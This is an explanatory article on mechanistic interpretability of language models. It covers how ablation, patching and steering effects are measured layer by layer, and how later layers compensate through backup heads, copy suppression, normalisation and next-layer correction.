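# Using layer-by-layer effects of an intervention to estimate its effect on a language model's behaviour

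## What an intervention on a hidden layer does and how its effect is measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Their basic experiment is the intervention, in which they change some internal quantity while the model runs, let the rest of the run proceed, and see how the output changes. If removing one part means the model no longer outputs "Paris" as the location of the Eiffel Tower, that part was probably involved in producing the answer.

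Most interventions on a language model take place well before its last layer. Each later layer computes its output from the altered input and may cancel or amplify the change. Some researchers therefore also measure the effect at each of these layers and ask whether the measurements predict the model's final behaviour.

### From tokens to next-token scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries. From there on each token position carries one running vector through the whole model, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. If h(l) stands for the residual stream after layer l, and F for the computation of the next layer, then

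h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

with different learned weights in F at every layer. Applying the rule from the first layer to the last, layer L, gives

h(L) = h(0) + F(h(0)) + F(h(1)) + … + F(h(L−1))

so the final state is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers added along the way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the stream as a shared channel between components. The additive form is what lets researchers split a prediction into contributions from separate parts.

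F contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each attention head moves information between positions. It compares the current position with itself and each earlier one, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then adds a weighted sum of those positions' vectors, transformed by learned matrices. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a larger set of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original width. In most designs the MLP takes its input after attention has added its output, so each layer has two steps in sequence.

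Before each of these components, and once more at the end, the model normalises the vector to a standard size. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries and then multiplies each by a learned constant. The output map, also called the unembedding, is a matrix that then turns the normalised final state into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials.

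The final normalisation complicates adding up the components' contributions. Removing a component usually makes the final vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution becomes larger.

### Changing an activation

An activation is any number or vector that the model computes on the way to its output. To intervene on an activation, such as the output a of an attention head on a prompt x, a researcher replaces it with another value a′ and lets the model recompute everything downstream. Ablation is an attempt to remove the component. As Oskin (2026) points out in *Through the Looking Glass*, a transformer has no natural null value for a component's output, so the researcher has to choose a replacement. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts. Resample ablation uses the component's output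 on a different prompt, and is usually repeated with several such prompts because the result from a single one is noisy.

How much the choice of replacement matters depends on what the researcher measures. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can damage a model's performance. It deletes information about the prompt, and it may also "spoof" later layers by inserting information that is false or that conflicts with the rest of the computation. To isolate the effect of deletion, they searched for the constant replacement that damaged performance least. They tested the small model GPT-2 on indirect object identification, in which it must finish a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the name Mary. For the median component, the damage under the best constant was 11 per cent of the damage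 under zero ablation, 18 per cent of that under resample ablation and 33 per cent of that under mean ablation. Most of the damage that the standard methods measured on this task therefore came from spoofing. The choice mattered much less when Oskin removed the largest contributors to a prediction from a twelve-layer model and counted how often the prediction changed. The three replacement values gave rates within seven percentage points of one another.

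*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs. First, the researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves its activations. Next, the researcher runs it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", the component carries information that separates the two landmarks. The test is narrow because the patch doesn't change what the prompts share, such as the language and the fact that the sentence is about a location.

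Patching also works in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, which amounts to resample ablation with a carefully chosen prompt. The two directions can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a case where either of two components is enough to produce the answer. Corrupting one of them in a clean run changes nothing, because the other still works, while restoring one in a corrupted run brings the answer back.

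Steering adds a vector v to the residual stream, changing h(l) to h(l) + αv, where α sets the strength, whereas ablation replaces activations. The vector is often the difference between the average activation on texts that express a concept and on texts that do not. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that ablation also belongs on a graded scale. For a pair of opposed prompts, they assign +1 to a component's normal value, −1 to its value on the opposite prompt and 0 to the midpoint. The positions of zero and mean ablation on this scale depend on the data and may differ from one prompt to the next.

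### Measuring the change at the output

The most common measure is the logit difference, the score of one candidate token minus the score of another, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". Raising all logits equally doesn't change this difference, but it does change the raw logit of the predicted token. When Oskin used that raw logit as the measure on GPT-2, the ratio of actual to expected damage came out negative, an artefact of the final normalisation. In patching experiments, researchers often rescale the logit difference so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean one.

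Probability is easier to explain than the logit difference, but it cannot fall below zero, so it may miss components that make the right answer less likely. When Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 on the indirect-object task after swapping a name, they found one of the two known heads of this kind using probability and both using the logit difference.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution with the original one. If p is the original probability of a token and q its probability after the intervention, the divergence is the sum of p·log(p/q) over the vocabulary. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, so it can reveal changes the researcher did not think to look for, but it does not show whether the right answer became more or less likely. Task accuracy is the coarsest of these measures. It does not change until the right answer stops being the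 most likely one, so an intervention can remove most of the model's preference for "Paris" and leave accuracy at 100 per cent.

Every measure needs a control. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B and asked it whether it had detected an injected thought. At the strongest setting in the first layer, steering raised the logit of "YES" minus that of "NO" by 3.19. It raised this difference by 3.22 on factual questions whose correct answer was no. Steering pushed the model towards "YES" whatever the question, so the first increase is not evidence of detection. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, uses another control, which compares an intervention's effect with that of other perturbations of the same size at the same place. This control can also be used on language models.

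### Total effect and direct effect

Let Y(x) be the chosen output measure on prompt x, and let Y(x; a→a′) be the same measure when the researcher replaces activation a by a′ and lets everything afterwards recompute. The total effect is

TE = Y(x; a→a′) − Y(x).

The direct effect is what remains if every other component keeps the output it had in the original run:

DE = Y(x; a→a′, all other components held) − Y(x).

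These definitions follow *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which took them from the general theory of causal inference. The direct effect on a token's logit can be calculated without running the model again. The final residual stream is a sum, so if the researcher also fixes the divisor σ of the final normalisation at its original value, the logit is linear in each component's output. The direct effect is then (a′ − a)·w/σ, where w is the output map's vector for that token, multiplied by the learned constants of the normalisation. Applying the output map to a component's output thus gives its direct effect, and ablating the component gives its total effect. Only components at the last token position can affect the next token directly, and the rest can affect it only through a later attention head.

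The two can differ widely, as a small example shows. Suppose a model has three layers and we track the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", ignoring normalisation. The initial vector contributes 1 to this difference, and layer 1 adds 4. Layer 2 raises the difference to 4 if it is lower and otherwise adds nothing. Layer 3 subtracts a fifth of the difference it receives.

| | Original run | Layer 1 zeroed, later layers recompute | Layer 1 zeroed, later layers held |
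|---|---|---|---|
| Initial vector | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 adds | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 adds | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer 3 adds | −1 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Final score | 4 | 3.2 | 0 |

The direct effect of removing layer 1 is 0 − 4 = −4. The total effect is 3.2 − 4 = −0.8. Accuracy does not change because the model still prefers "Paris".

In real models, ablating a component can do less damage than its direct effect implies, even though ablation also deprives later components of their input. McGrath and colleagues found this for most prompts and layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Other layers compensated for part of the damage, which is the "Hydra effect" of the paper's title. In Oskin's twelve-layer model, removing the top contributors lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42 to 50 per cent of their summed direct contributions.

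A component's direct effect can also be larger than its total effect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) compares the two effects for 45 components of a Chinchilla model answering multiple-choice questions. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while one head in layer 24 had a large total effect that came mostly through other heads. Sometimes the two measures give similar results. *Successor Heads* (2023) studies attention heads that turn an item such as "Monday" into the next in its series. That job accounted for 33 per cent of the studied head's usefulness when measured by direct effect and 30 per cent when measured by total effect. A researcher cannot tell in advance how the two effects will compare.

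### The effect at each later layer

The total effect is a single number taken at the end. A layer-wise effect is the same kind of difference taken earlier. Choose a quantity q(m) that depends on what happens at layer m. After an intervention at layer l, the layer-wise effect at m is

E(l, m) = q(m) with the intervention − q(m) without it, for every m from l+1 to L.

If q is the output measure and m is the last layer, this is again the total effect. In the example, with the running score as q, removing layer 1 makes the score 4 lower at layer 1, 1 lower after layer 2 and 0.8 lower after layer 3. We can see from this sequence that the recovery happens in layer 2, which we couldn't tell from the final figure of −0.8 alone.

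The quantity q can be, for example, the prediction decoded from layer m by a tool such as the logit lens or the tuned lens, the vector that layer m adds, or the angle between the altered residual stream and the original one. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that an intervention about an eighth of the way through each of ten models rotated a small part of the residual stream, one closely tied to the prediction, by 102 degrees on average. Later layers partly undid such changes before the output.

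The distinction between direct and total effects also applies to effects on individual layers. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that skips a layer s, runs every later layer on the altered stream, and compares what each of them adds with what it normally adds. A second experiment subtracts layer s's contribution from the input of one later layer and recomputes only that layer. Skipping layer s measures its total effect on a later layer, including changes passed on through the layers in between, while the subtraction shows whether the later layer depends on layer s directly.

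### What a component contributes, and what happens without it

A null result at the output shows what the model will do if someone changes a component, but it doesn't show what that component contributes in the intact model.

Suppose layer 2 in the example raised the score to 5 instead of 4. Zeroing layer 1 would then have a total effect of zero, even though layer 1 supplies four of the five points that reach layer 3 in every normal run. Zero is the right answer for an engineer who wants to know whether deleting layer 1 would change the model's replies, but it would badly mislead a researcher who wants to know where the intact model computes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against reading a weak ablation effect as a sign that a component is unimportant.

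In the original example, layer 2 adds nothing in the normal run, and its direct and total effects are both zero. Ablating layers only one at a time would therefore miss its importance. When layer 1 has already been removed, removing layer 2 as well lowers the final score from 3.2 to 0.8. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes causal importance in a model that repairs itself as "conditional on what remains available".

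A large effect at the output does not settle the first question either. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance, which an intervention can establish, from causal role, the operation a component performs. In their parallel from neuroscience, suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to that region the bird recovers its song. The sudden loss had disrupted downstream circuits, so its immediate effect exaggerated the region's own contribution to singing.

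The direct effect is an incomplete measure because it leaves out a component's effects through other components. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects, although those layers had almost no direct effect. In the intact model, the early layers contributed through later components, so finding their contribution requires examining those later components.

An intervention's effect is harder to estimate the further the changed layer is from the output. No later layer can respond to a change in the last layer, so the total and direct effects can differ only through the rest of that layer and the final normalisation. After a change in layer 5 of a 32-layer model, 27 layers can respond, and their attention heads can carry the change to other token positions and back. These layers are also nonlinear, so doubling the intervention may not double its effect, and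 the effect of two changes together may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

No simple rule determines whether a change grows or fades as it passes through later layers. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) computed the derivatives of each transformer component's output with respect to its input, and found that attention and MLPs expand small perturbations while normalisation and the residual connection limit that growth. The direction of a change also drifts. In Oskin's model, a vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the output map, while one added in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths.

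## How later layers compensate for an intervention

### Backup heads in GPT-2

Researchers first noticed compensation in the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 reads that John and Mary went to the office and that John gave away a book, and has to name Mary as the recipient. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this. It found 26 heads that together account for most of the model's performance on the task. Three of these, the "name movers", attend mostly to "Mary" from the last position and copy it to the output, because earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice and turn the name movers' attention away from it. Two other heads, the "negative name movers", also attend to names but lower the scores of the names they attend to.

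Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This reduced the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one by only 5 per cent, from 3.56 in the intact model.

Other heads compensated for the removal. Eight that had a sizeable direct effect afterwards were named backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these behaved like weak name movers, two copied both names equally, and two attended mainly to "John". The two negative name movers also changed, lowering the right name's score less than before. One of them, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), began to favour the right name.

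Because of the backup heads, an explanation of a model's behaviour can match the model's normal output and still be incomplete. A shorter list of heads, without the backup and negative ones, reproduced the normal logit difference at least as well as the full list did. But when Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the short list and the whole model, the whole model kept far more of its performance. They therefore ask that an explanation also match the model after such removals.

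### The Hydra effect in a larger model

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in their 32-layer Chinchilla model by removing whole attention or MLP layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they tracked the score of the intact model's top-ranked token relative to the average score of all tokens. They then ablated one layer at the last token position, using values from 15 other prompts, and recorded how much each later layer contributed directly to that score. Repeating this for every layer gives a grid, with the ablated layer on one axis and the measured layer on the other.

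To add up the responses, let A(m) and M(m) be the direct contributions of the attention heads and the MLP in layer m during the normal run, and A′(m) and M′(m) their contributions after an ablation of the attention heads in layer l. The compensatory effect is

CE = sum over m = l+1 … L of [A′(m) − A(m)] + sum over m = l … L of [M′(m) − M(m)].

The second sum starts at layer l itself because that layer's MLP comes after its attention heads. If the final normalisation does not change, the total effect is the direct effect plus the compensatory effect. In the three-layer example of the previous section, removing layer 1 had a direct effect of −4. Layer 2 then added 3 instead of nothing, and layer 3 subtracted 0.8 instead of 1. The compensatory effect is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2, so the total effect is −4 + 3.2 = −0.8.

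Layers 2 and 3 compensate in different ways, and *The Hydra Effect* has a toy model of each. In both models, the output is y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input and x is a component that equals u in a normal run. In the self-repair model, f is 0 when x = u and equals u otherwise, so setting x to 0 leaves the output at u. In the erasure model, f is −x, so the output is 0 whatever the value of x. Ablating x therefore has zero total effect in both models, even though x produces the whole output of a normal run in the self-repair model and contributes nothing to the output in the erasure model.

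Chinchilla partly showed both effects. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues plotted, the attention heads in layer 20 contributed much more to the top token's score after an earlier attention layer was removed, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Many late MLPs lower the top token's score in normal runs, but they lowered it less when the attention layer that had promoted the token was removed.

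Compensation was most predictable after ablations of the attention heads in layer 23, where a straight line relating the layer's direct effect to the compensatory effect explained 92 per cent of the variance across prompts. This percentage measures only predictability, and it would be 100 even if later layers always restored exactly a tenth of the loss. The slope of the line measures the fraction restored, and it was below 1 for every layer past the thirteenth, so compensation was incomplete. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

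The paper is named after the Hydra, a monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The comparison fits the earlier ablations better than the later ones. After early ablations, changes in attention made up much of the response. By layer 22, the MLPs' response predicted the compensation better than attention's did, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLPs erasing less. The 92 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects reduced erasure, and backup heads contribute little to it. The experiment tracked only one token's score. An ablated layer may supply other information that later layers use, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether anything replaces it.

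### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of what a model reads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead resample-ablated one attention head at a time, on general text of the kind used for pretraining, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For the score of the correct next token, they defined

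repair = total effect − direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Most heads contribute noticeably to only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2 per cent of tokens to which each head contributed most.

Repair occurred in every model family studied, mainly for heads in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. For one head in Pythia 410M that often made large contributions, the size of the contribution did not clearly indicate how much damage ablating it would do. A researcher therefore cannot correct an ablation result for compensation by multiplying it by a standard factor.

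The repair can also be negative, meaning that ablating a helpful head reduces performance by more than the head contributed directly. Rushing and Nanda call this "downstream breakage", because later components do worse without the head's output. They did not study it further, but one would expect it after an ablation in the early layers, which affect the output almost entirely through later components. Repair and breakage can also occur together, so a total effect close to the direct effect may mean that later layers did not respond, or that some repaired about as much as others broke.

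### Erasure by neurons and attention heads

Rushing and Nanda illustrate erasure with a component that adds some amount, say 1, to a token's score, and a later component that responds by subtracting 0.7. Together they add 0.3. If a researcher removes the first component, the second stops subtracting, and the score falls by 0.3. The formula above counts the other 0.7 as repair, although no component has replaced what the first one contributed.

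In the last MLP layer, a few neurons often do a large part of the compensating. When one head in layer 30 of Llama 7B was ablated, the neuron that compensated most, out of that layer's 11,008, made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect on more than 40 per cent of the tokens tested. Such neurons had usually been lowering the token's score and now lowered it less. Many other neurons changed slightly, some in each direction, and their changes largely cancelled out. The neurons that compensate most differ from prompt to prompt. In a test on Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16 per cent of tokens, so a researcher could not identify these neurons once and switch them off in every later experiment.

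*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives a much fuller account of how the erasing works in one attention head, head 10.7 of GPT-2. This is the negative name mover that changed sign in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" because the word has already occurred. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the score of "love" as the next word, which makes "war" more likely.

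McDougall and colleagues checked this account against the head's weights. When they fed the head a vector representing a prediction of a token, it attended most strongly to that same token for 95.72 per cent of the vocabulary. When the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose scores it lowered most in 84.70 per cent of cases. They also deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. On ordinary web text, the remaining copy suppression preserved 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the output, measured by KL divergence.

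This explains part of the compensation in the indirect-object task. Without the name movers, earlier layers no longer predict "Mary" strongly, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and subtract less from its score. McDougall and colleagues calculated each later head's share of the compensation by dividing the change in its contribution by the total change across all later components. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent.

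Backup heads respond in the opposite way. They attend to a name less while the name movers are predicting it, and they raise the score of whatever they attend to. Removing the name movers therefore increases both their attention to "Mary" and the score they give it. Something in the name movers' output must normally reduce their attention to the name. McDougall and colleagues removed from the backup heads' input only the part of that output that directly raises the score of "Mary", and most of the backup heads hardly changed. The signal therefore lies in some other part of the output, which they did not identify. A method that only decodes which token each layer predicts could miss it.

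### Rescaling by the final normalisation

A model can compensate even when no later head or neuron responds. Suppose a researcher ablates a head so late that its output goes straight to the final normalisation. Let s be the token's original score, σ the original divisor and σ′ the divisor after the ablation. The new score is (σ/σ′)(s + DE), where DE is the direct effect, so

TE = (σ/σ′ − 1)·s + (σ/σ′)·DE.

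If the score is 10, the direct effect is −0.5 and the ratio σ/σ′ is 1.02, the total effect is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2 per cent change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the direct effect because it scales the whole score, which is usually much larger than one head's contribution. The divisor usually shrinks because the output of a head that promotes the right token tends to point in much the same direction as the rest of the residual stream.

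In the Pythia models, the attention heads and MLP in each layer read the same input, so when a last-layer head is ablated, only the normalisation can compensate. Rushing and Nanda still found repair. For one last-layer head in Pythia 160M, zero ablation could raise the correct token's score even when the head had been helping to predict it. On the tokens to which another head in that layer contributed most, the normalisation's divisor shrank in every case under zero ablation, in 98.75 per cent under mean ablation and in 90.66 per cent under resample ablation.

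Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. This figure depends heavily on their choice to limit the repair counted on each token to between 0 and 100 per cent of the head's contribution. Without these limits, a few tokens with tiny contributions produced enormous percentages. They treat the result as a sign that the effect is common, not as a precise measurement. Rescaling is the easiest kind of compensation to avoid, since a researcher can keep the divisor at its original value during the ablation.

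### Correction by the next layer in ordinary runs

Copy suppression operates whether or not anyone has intervened. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, by Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), reports a much broader kind of opposition in undisturbed models. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream and the vectors that the other layers add, over about 100,000 tokens of text. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

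In five of the seven model families examined (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the vectors added by neighbouring layers tended to oppose each other, with an average cosine typically between −0.15 and −0.3, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs. If two neighbouring layers add vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly at right angles or reinforced each other. The opposition was clearest in the first two-thirds of each model. The other two families, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, did not show it.

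These numbers are small but too far from zero to be due to chance. When Patrawala and colleagues compared neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B on different tokens, the cosines averaged almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033. The pattern develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5 per cent of pretraining and visible after 21 per cent.

The outputs of two consecutive layers can have a negative cosine because the second layer responds to the first, or because both depend on something earlier. To test whether the second layer was responding, the researchers multiplied the first layer's contribution by a factor between 0 and 2 before passing it to the next layer. The next layer opposed the contribution more strongly as the factor increased, and the relationship was nearly linear. At a factor of 0, which removes the contribution, the cosine between the removed vector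 and the next layer's output often became positive, especially in earlier layers. The next layer was then adding some of the contribution back instead of cancelling part of it, which would appear as compensation in an ablation.

Patrawala and colleagues then asked which parts of a contribution the next layer removes. They computed the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's output with respect to its input. When a small vector Δ is added to the input, the layer adds roughly JΔ in response, so the stream changes by roughly Δ + JΔ in total. The symmetric part of the matrix, (J + Jᵀ)/2, has perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue. If Δ lies along an eigenvector, the layer's response in that direction is Δ multiplied by the eigenvalue. In that direction, the layer cancels the change completely if the eigenvalue is −1, leaves it alone if the eigenvalue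 is 0, and increases it by half if the eigenvalue is 0.5.

The analysis used the 50 directions that accounted for the most variance in each layer's contribution. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues of the next layer's Jacobian clustered around −1, with a smaller cluster near 0.5. Where they did not, the eigenvalues clustered around 0. So an opposing layer cancels some parts of the contribution almost entirely and strengthens others, rather than reducing all of it by a fifth. However, the 50 directions account for only a little over 15 per cent of a contribution's variance. The Jacobian is also accurate only for small changes, with an error of about 5 per cent for changes of up to a tenth of the contribution.

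The researchers suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which has more context, removes those that do not fit. For instance, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove two of them. The researchers did not test this idea.

Patrawala and colleagues also did not test the link they draw to steering, but it follows naturally from the eigenvalues. A small steering vector along a direction with an eigenvalue near −1 would be almost gone one layer later. In earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers had to set features to up to ten times their highest observed value to change the model's behaviour, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that correction by the next layer may be one reason. In their scaling test, the correction began to weaken once a contribution was more than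 two or three times its normal size. If they are right, smaller steering vectors should be enough along directions that the next layer does not correct.

### Recomputation from information left intact

A model may hold other copies of the information that an intervention changes, and these can undo the edit. Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer transformer, shows how. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello until it almost always predicted legal moves. They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the residual stream. To edit the board, they adjusted the stream at the latest move until a probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. If the model uses this information, it should now predict moves that are legal on the altered board.

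Li and colleagues expected an edit at a single layer to fail because it changes the vector at only one position. The vectors at earlier positions still encode the original game, and attention heads in later layers read from them. In one example they show, they flipped a disc at the fifth layer, but the probe's output at the next layer showed it in its original colour again. They flipped it again at each following layer, and after some repetitions it stayed flipped.

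Repeating the edit at every layer from layer 4 to the last gave the best results. An error was either a legal move that the model left out or an illegal move that it predicted. Judged against the altered board, the edited model averaged 0.12 errors per position over 1,000 test positions, compared with 2.68 for the unedited model. The method worked equally well on 1,000 boards that legal play could never produce, where the edited model averaged 0.06 errors and the unedited model 2.59.

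Attention heads doing their normal job of working out the board from the earlier moves would restore the disc, so no backup component is needed to explain why it changed back. But a researcher who had edited only one layer might have concluded that the model doesn't use the board to choose moves. The repeated edits show that it does, but not which layer uses the information.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found a simpler edit for the same network. They added a fixed direction to the residual stream at every layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also had to intervene at enough layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that the stream may still contain information that earlier layers wrote and the edit did not change, or that later layers may repair the damage, as in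 the Hydra effect. Repeating the edit would work in either case, so we cannot tell from its success which explanation is right. We might be able to tell by editing the earlier positions as well, because a single-layer edit should then last longer if later layers had been recovering the board from those positions.

### Why models compensate

Wang and colleagues guessed that compensation comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout, and the model still compensates, so dropout is not necessary for compensation. Dropout might still strengthen compensation in models that use it, but testing this would require comparing models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

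McGrath and colleagues find this compensation puzzling, since nobody ablates a model in normal use and protecting against it would seem to waste parameters. They conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks a component, and that a network with backup components then performs better. They call this "natural dropout" and present no evidence for it.

A simpler explanation is that most compensation is a by-product of mechanisms with other functions. The final normalisation keeps vectors at a standard size, and it restores lost scores only because an ablation happens to shorten the vector. Copy suppression helps the intact model. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direct effect of head 10.7, GPT-2 went from slightly too confident in its predictions to not confident enough. The next layer makes corrections on nearly every token of ordinary text. None of these mechanisms requires training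 to have favoured robustness to ablation. Rushing and Nanda add that some apparent repair may just be erratic behaviour on activations that don't normally occur in the model (see the next section).

These mechanisms do not share a single cause, however. GPT-2 has backup heads and copy suppression but no general opposition between neighbouring layers. Normalisation does not seem to explain the opposition seen in other models. It rescales the stream each layer reads, which removes information about the original vector's length, so a layer might write too much and the next layer might correct it. But Patrawala and colleagues found that the opposition persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalise in different places. Normalisation also would not explain why the next layer cancels some directions and strengthens others.

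Backup heads are the hardest case for the by-product explanation, because on the indirect-object task they seem to act only when another head fails. Rushing and Nanda propose that they are not actually responding to the failure. Under their "iterative inference" hypothesis, the residual stream holds a rough prediction of the next token, and each layer reduces whatever error remains. Several heads in different layers can copy names. Normally the first to act leaves no error for the others to correct, but if it is missing, the error remains and a later head reduces it.

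Some evidence supports this. The supposed backup heads copy names on more general text without any ablation. They also start copying names on the indirect-object task when given the version of the stream that the name movers normally read. Some heads also do less when their work already appears to be done. Rushing and Nanda added the output of one head in GPT-2 Medium to that head's own input, and its direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added.

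But iterative inference does not explain everything. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that later layers do not seem to compensate for interventions on heads that attend to the previous token, or on induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. The heads that turn the name movers' attention away from "John" are also part of a chain in which each step needs the one before, which does not look like gradual improvement of a guess. The by-product explanation is convincing for normalisation and erasure, and plausible but much less certain for backup heads. If iterative inference does explain backup heads, compensation should be strongest for tasks that heads in several layers can do, such as copying a name, and weak for tasks that only one early head does.

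## How interventions push activations outside their normal range

During training, each layer learns to process the activations that text produces in the layers before it. An intervention can give a later layer activations that no text would produce, which researchers call off-distribution. The layer was not trained on such activations, so its output may be unaffected, become erratic, or happen to give the answer the researcher was looking for.

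Strictly speaking, almost every steered activation is off-distribution. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, under mild assumptions about the model. A model accepts a limited number of prompts, so its residual stream at any layer can reach only a limited number of points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector shifts those points, and the probability that a shifted point lands exactly on another reachable one is zero. Even a vector built to match another prompt's activation at one token position will almost surely fail to match that prompt's activation at the next.

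The theorem concerns exact matches, though. Changing an activation in the tenth decimal place would also move it outside the set of reachable points, but we wouldn't expect this to noticeably affect later layers. The practical questions are how far an activation is from natural ones, in which direction, and how it affects the later layers.

### Changing one of two linked features

Suppose half of all prompts are in French and half are in English. One feature, a, tracks whether a passage is in French, and another, b, tracks whether the next word should be French. Both equal 3 on French text and 1 on English text, so the only natural combinations (a, b) are (3, 3) and (1, 1). A neuron in the next layer outputs b − a − 0.5 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so it outputs 0 on all ordinary text. A researcher now takes a French prompt and changes only a.

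| Replacement for a | Resulting (a, b) | Distance to nearest natural point | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 3) | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Mean | (2, 3) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noise that adds 1 | (4, 3) | 1 | 0 |
| Noise that subtracts 1 | (2, 3) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Resample, English prompt | (1, 3) | 2 | 1.5 |
| Resample, French prompt | (3, 3) | 0 | 0 |

Most of these replacements activate a neuron that ordinary text never activates, and its output then affects the prediction. Zero does worst here because it is far from the normal values of a. The mean, 2, is closer, but no real prompt gives a that value. Resampling from an English prompt gives an ordinary value of a, but the result is still off-distribution because that value never occurs with b = 3. The ranking could change with a different neuron. For example, a neuron that responded to a − b would react to the upward noise but not to the other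 replacements.

Copying both features from the same English prompt gives (1, 1), which occurs naturally. Replacing more activations together is therefore safer, but the researcher no longer learns what feature a does by itself. Even then, other token positions still hold activations from the French text, so the whole state may be one that no prompt produces.

Adding random Gaussian noise was once a standard way to corrupt a prompt. Early experiments on factual recall added it to the vectors of the prompt's subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the subject for another of the same kind, and found that the two methods could give different results about which components were important. Attention patterns in the noised runs suggested that the noise had disrupted the model's normal mechanisms, and Zhang and Nanda recommended swapping. With a swapped subject,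 the activations in the corrupted run come from a real prompt, although patching then mixes activations from two prompts, as in the example.

### The constant that does the least damage

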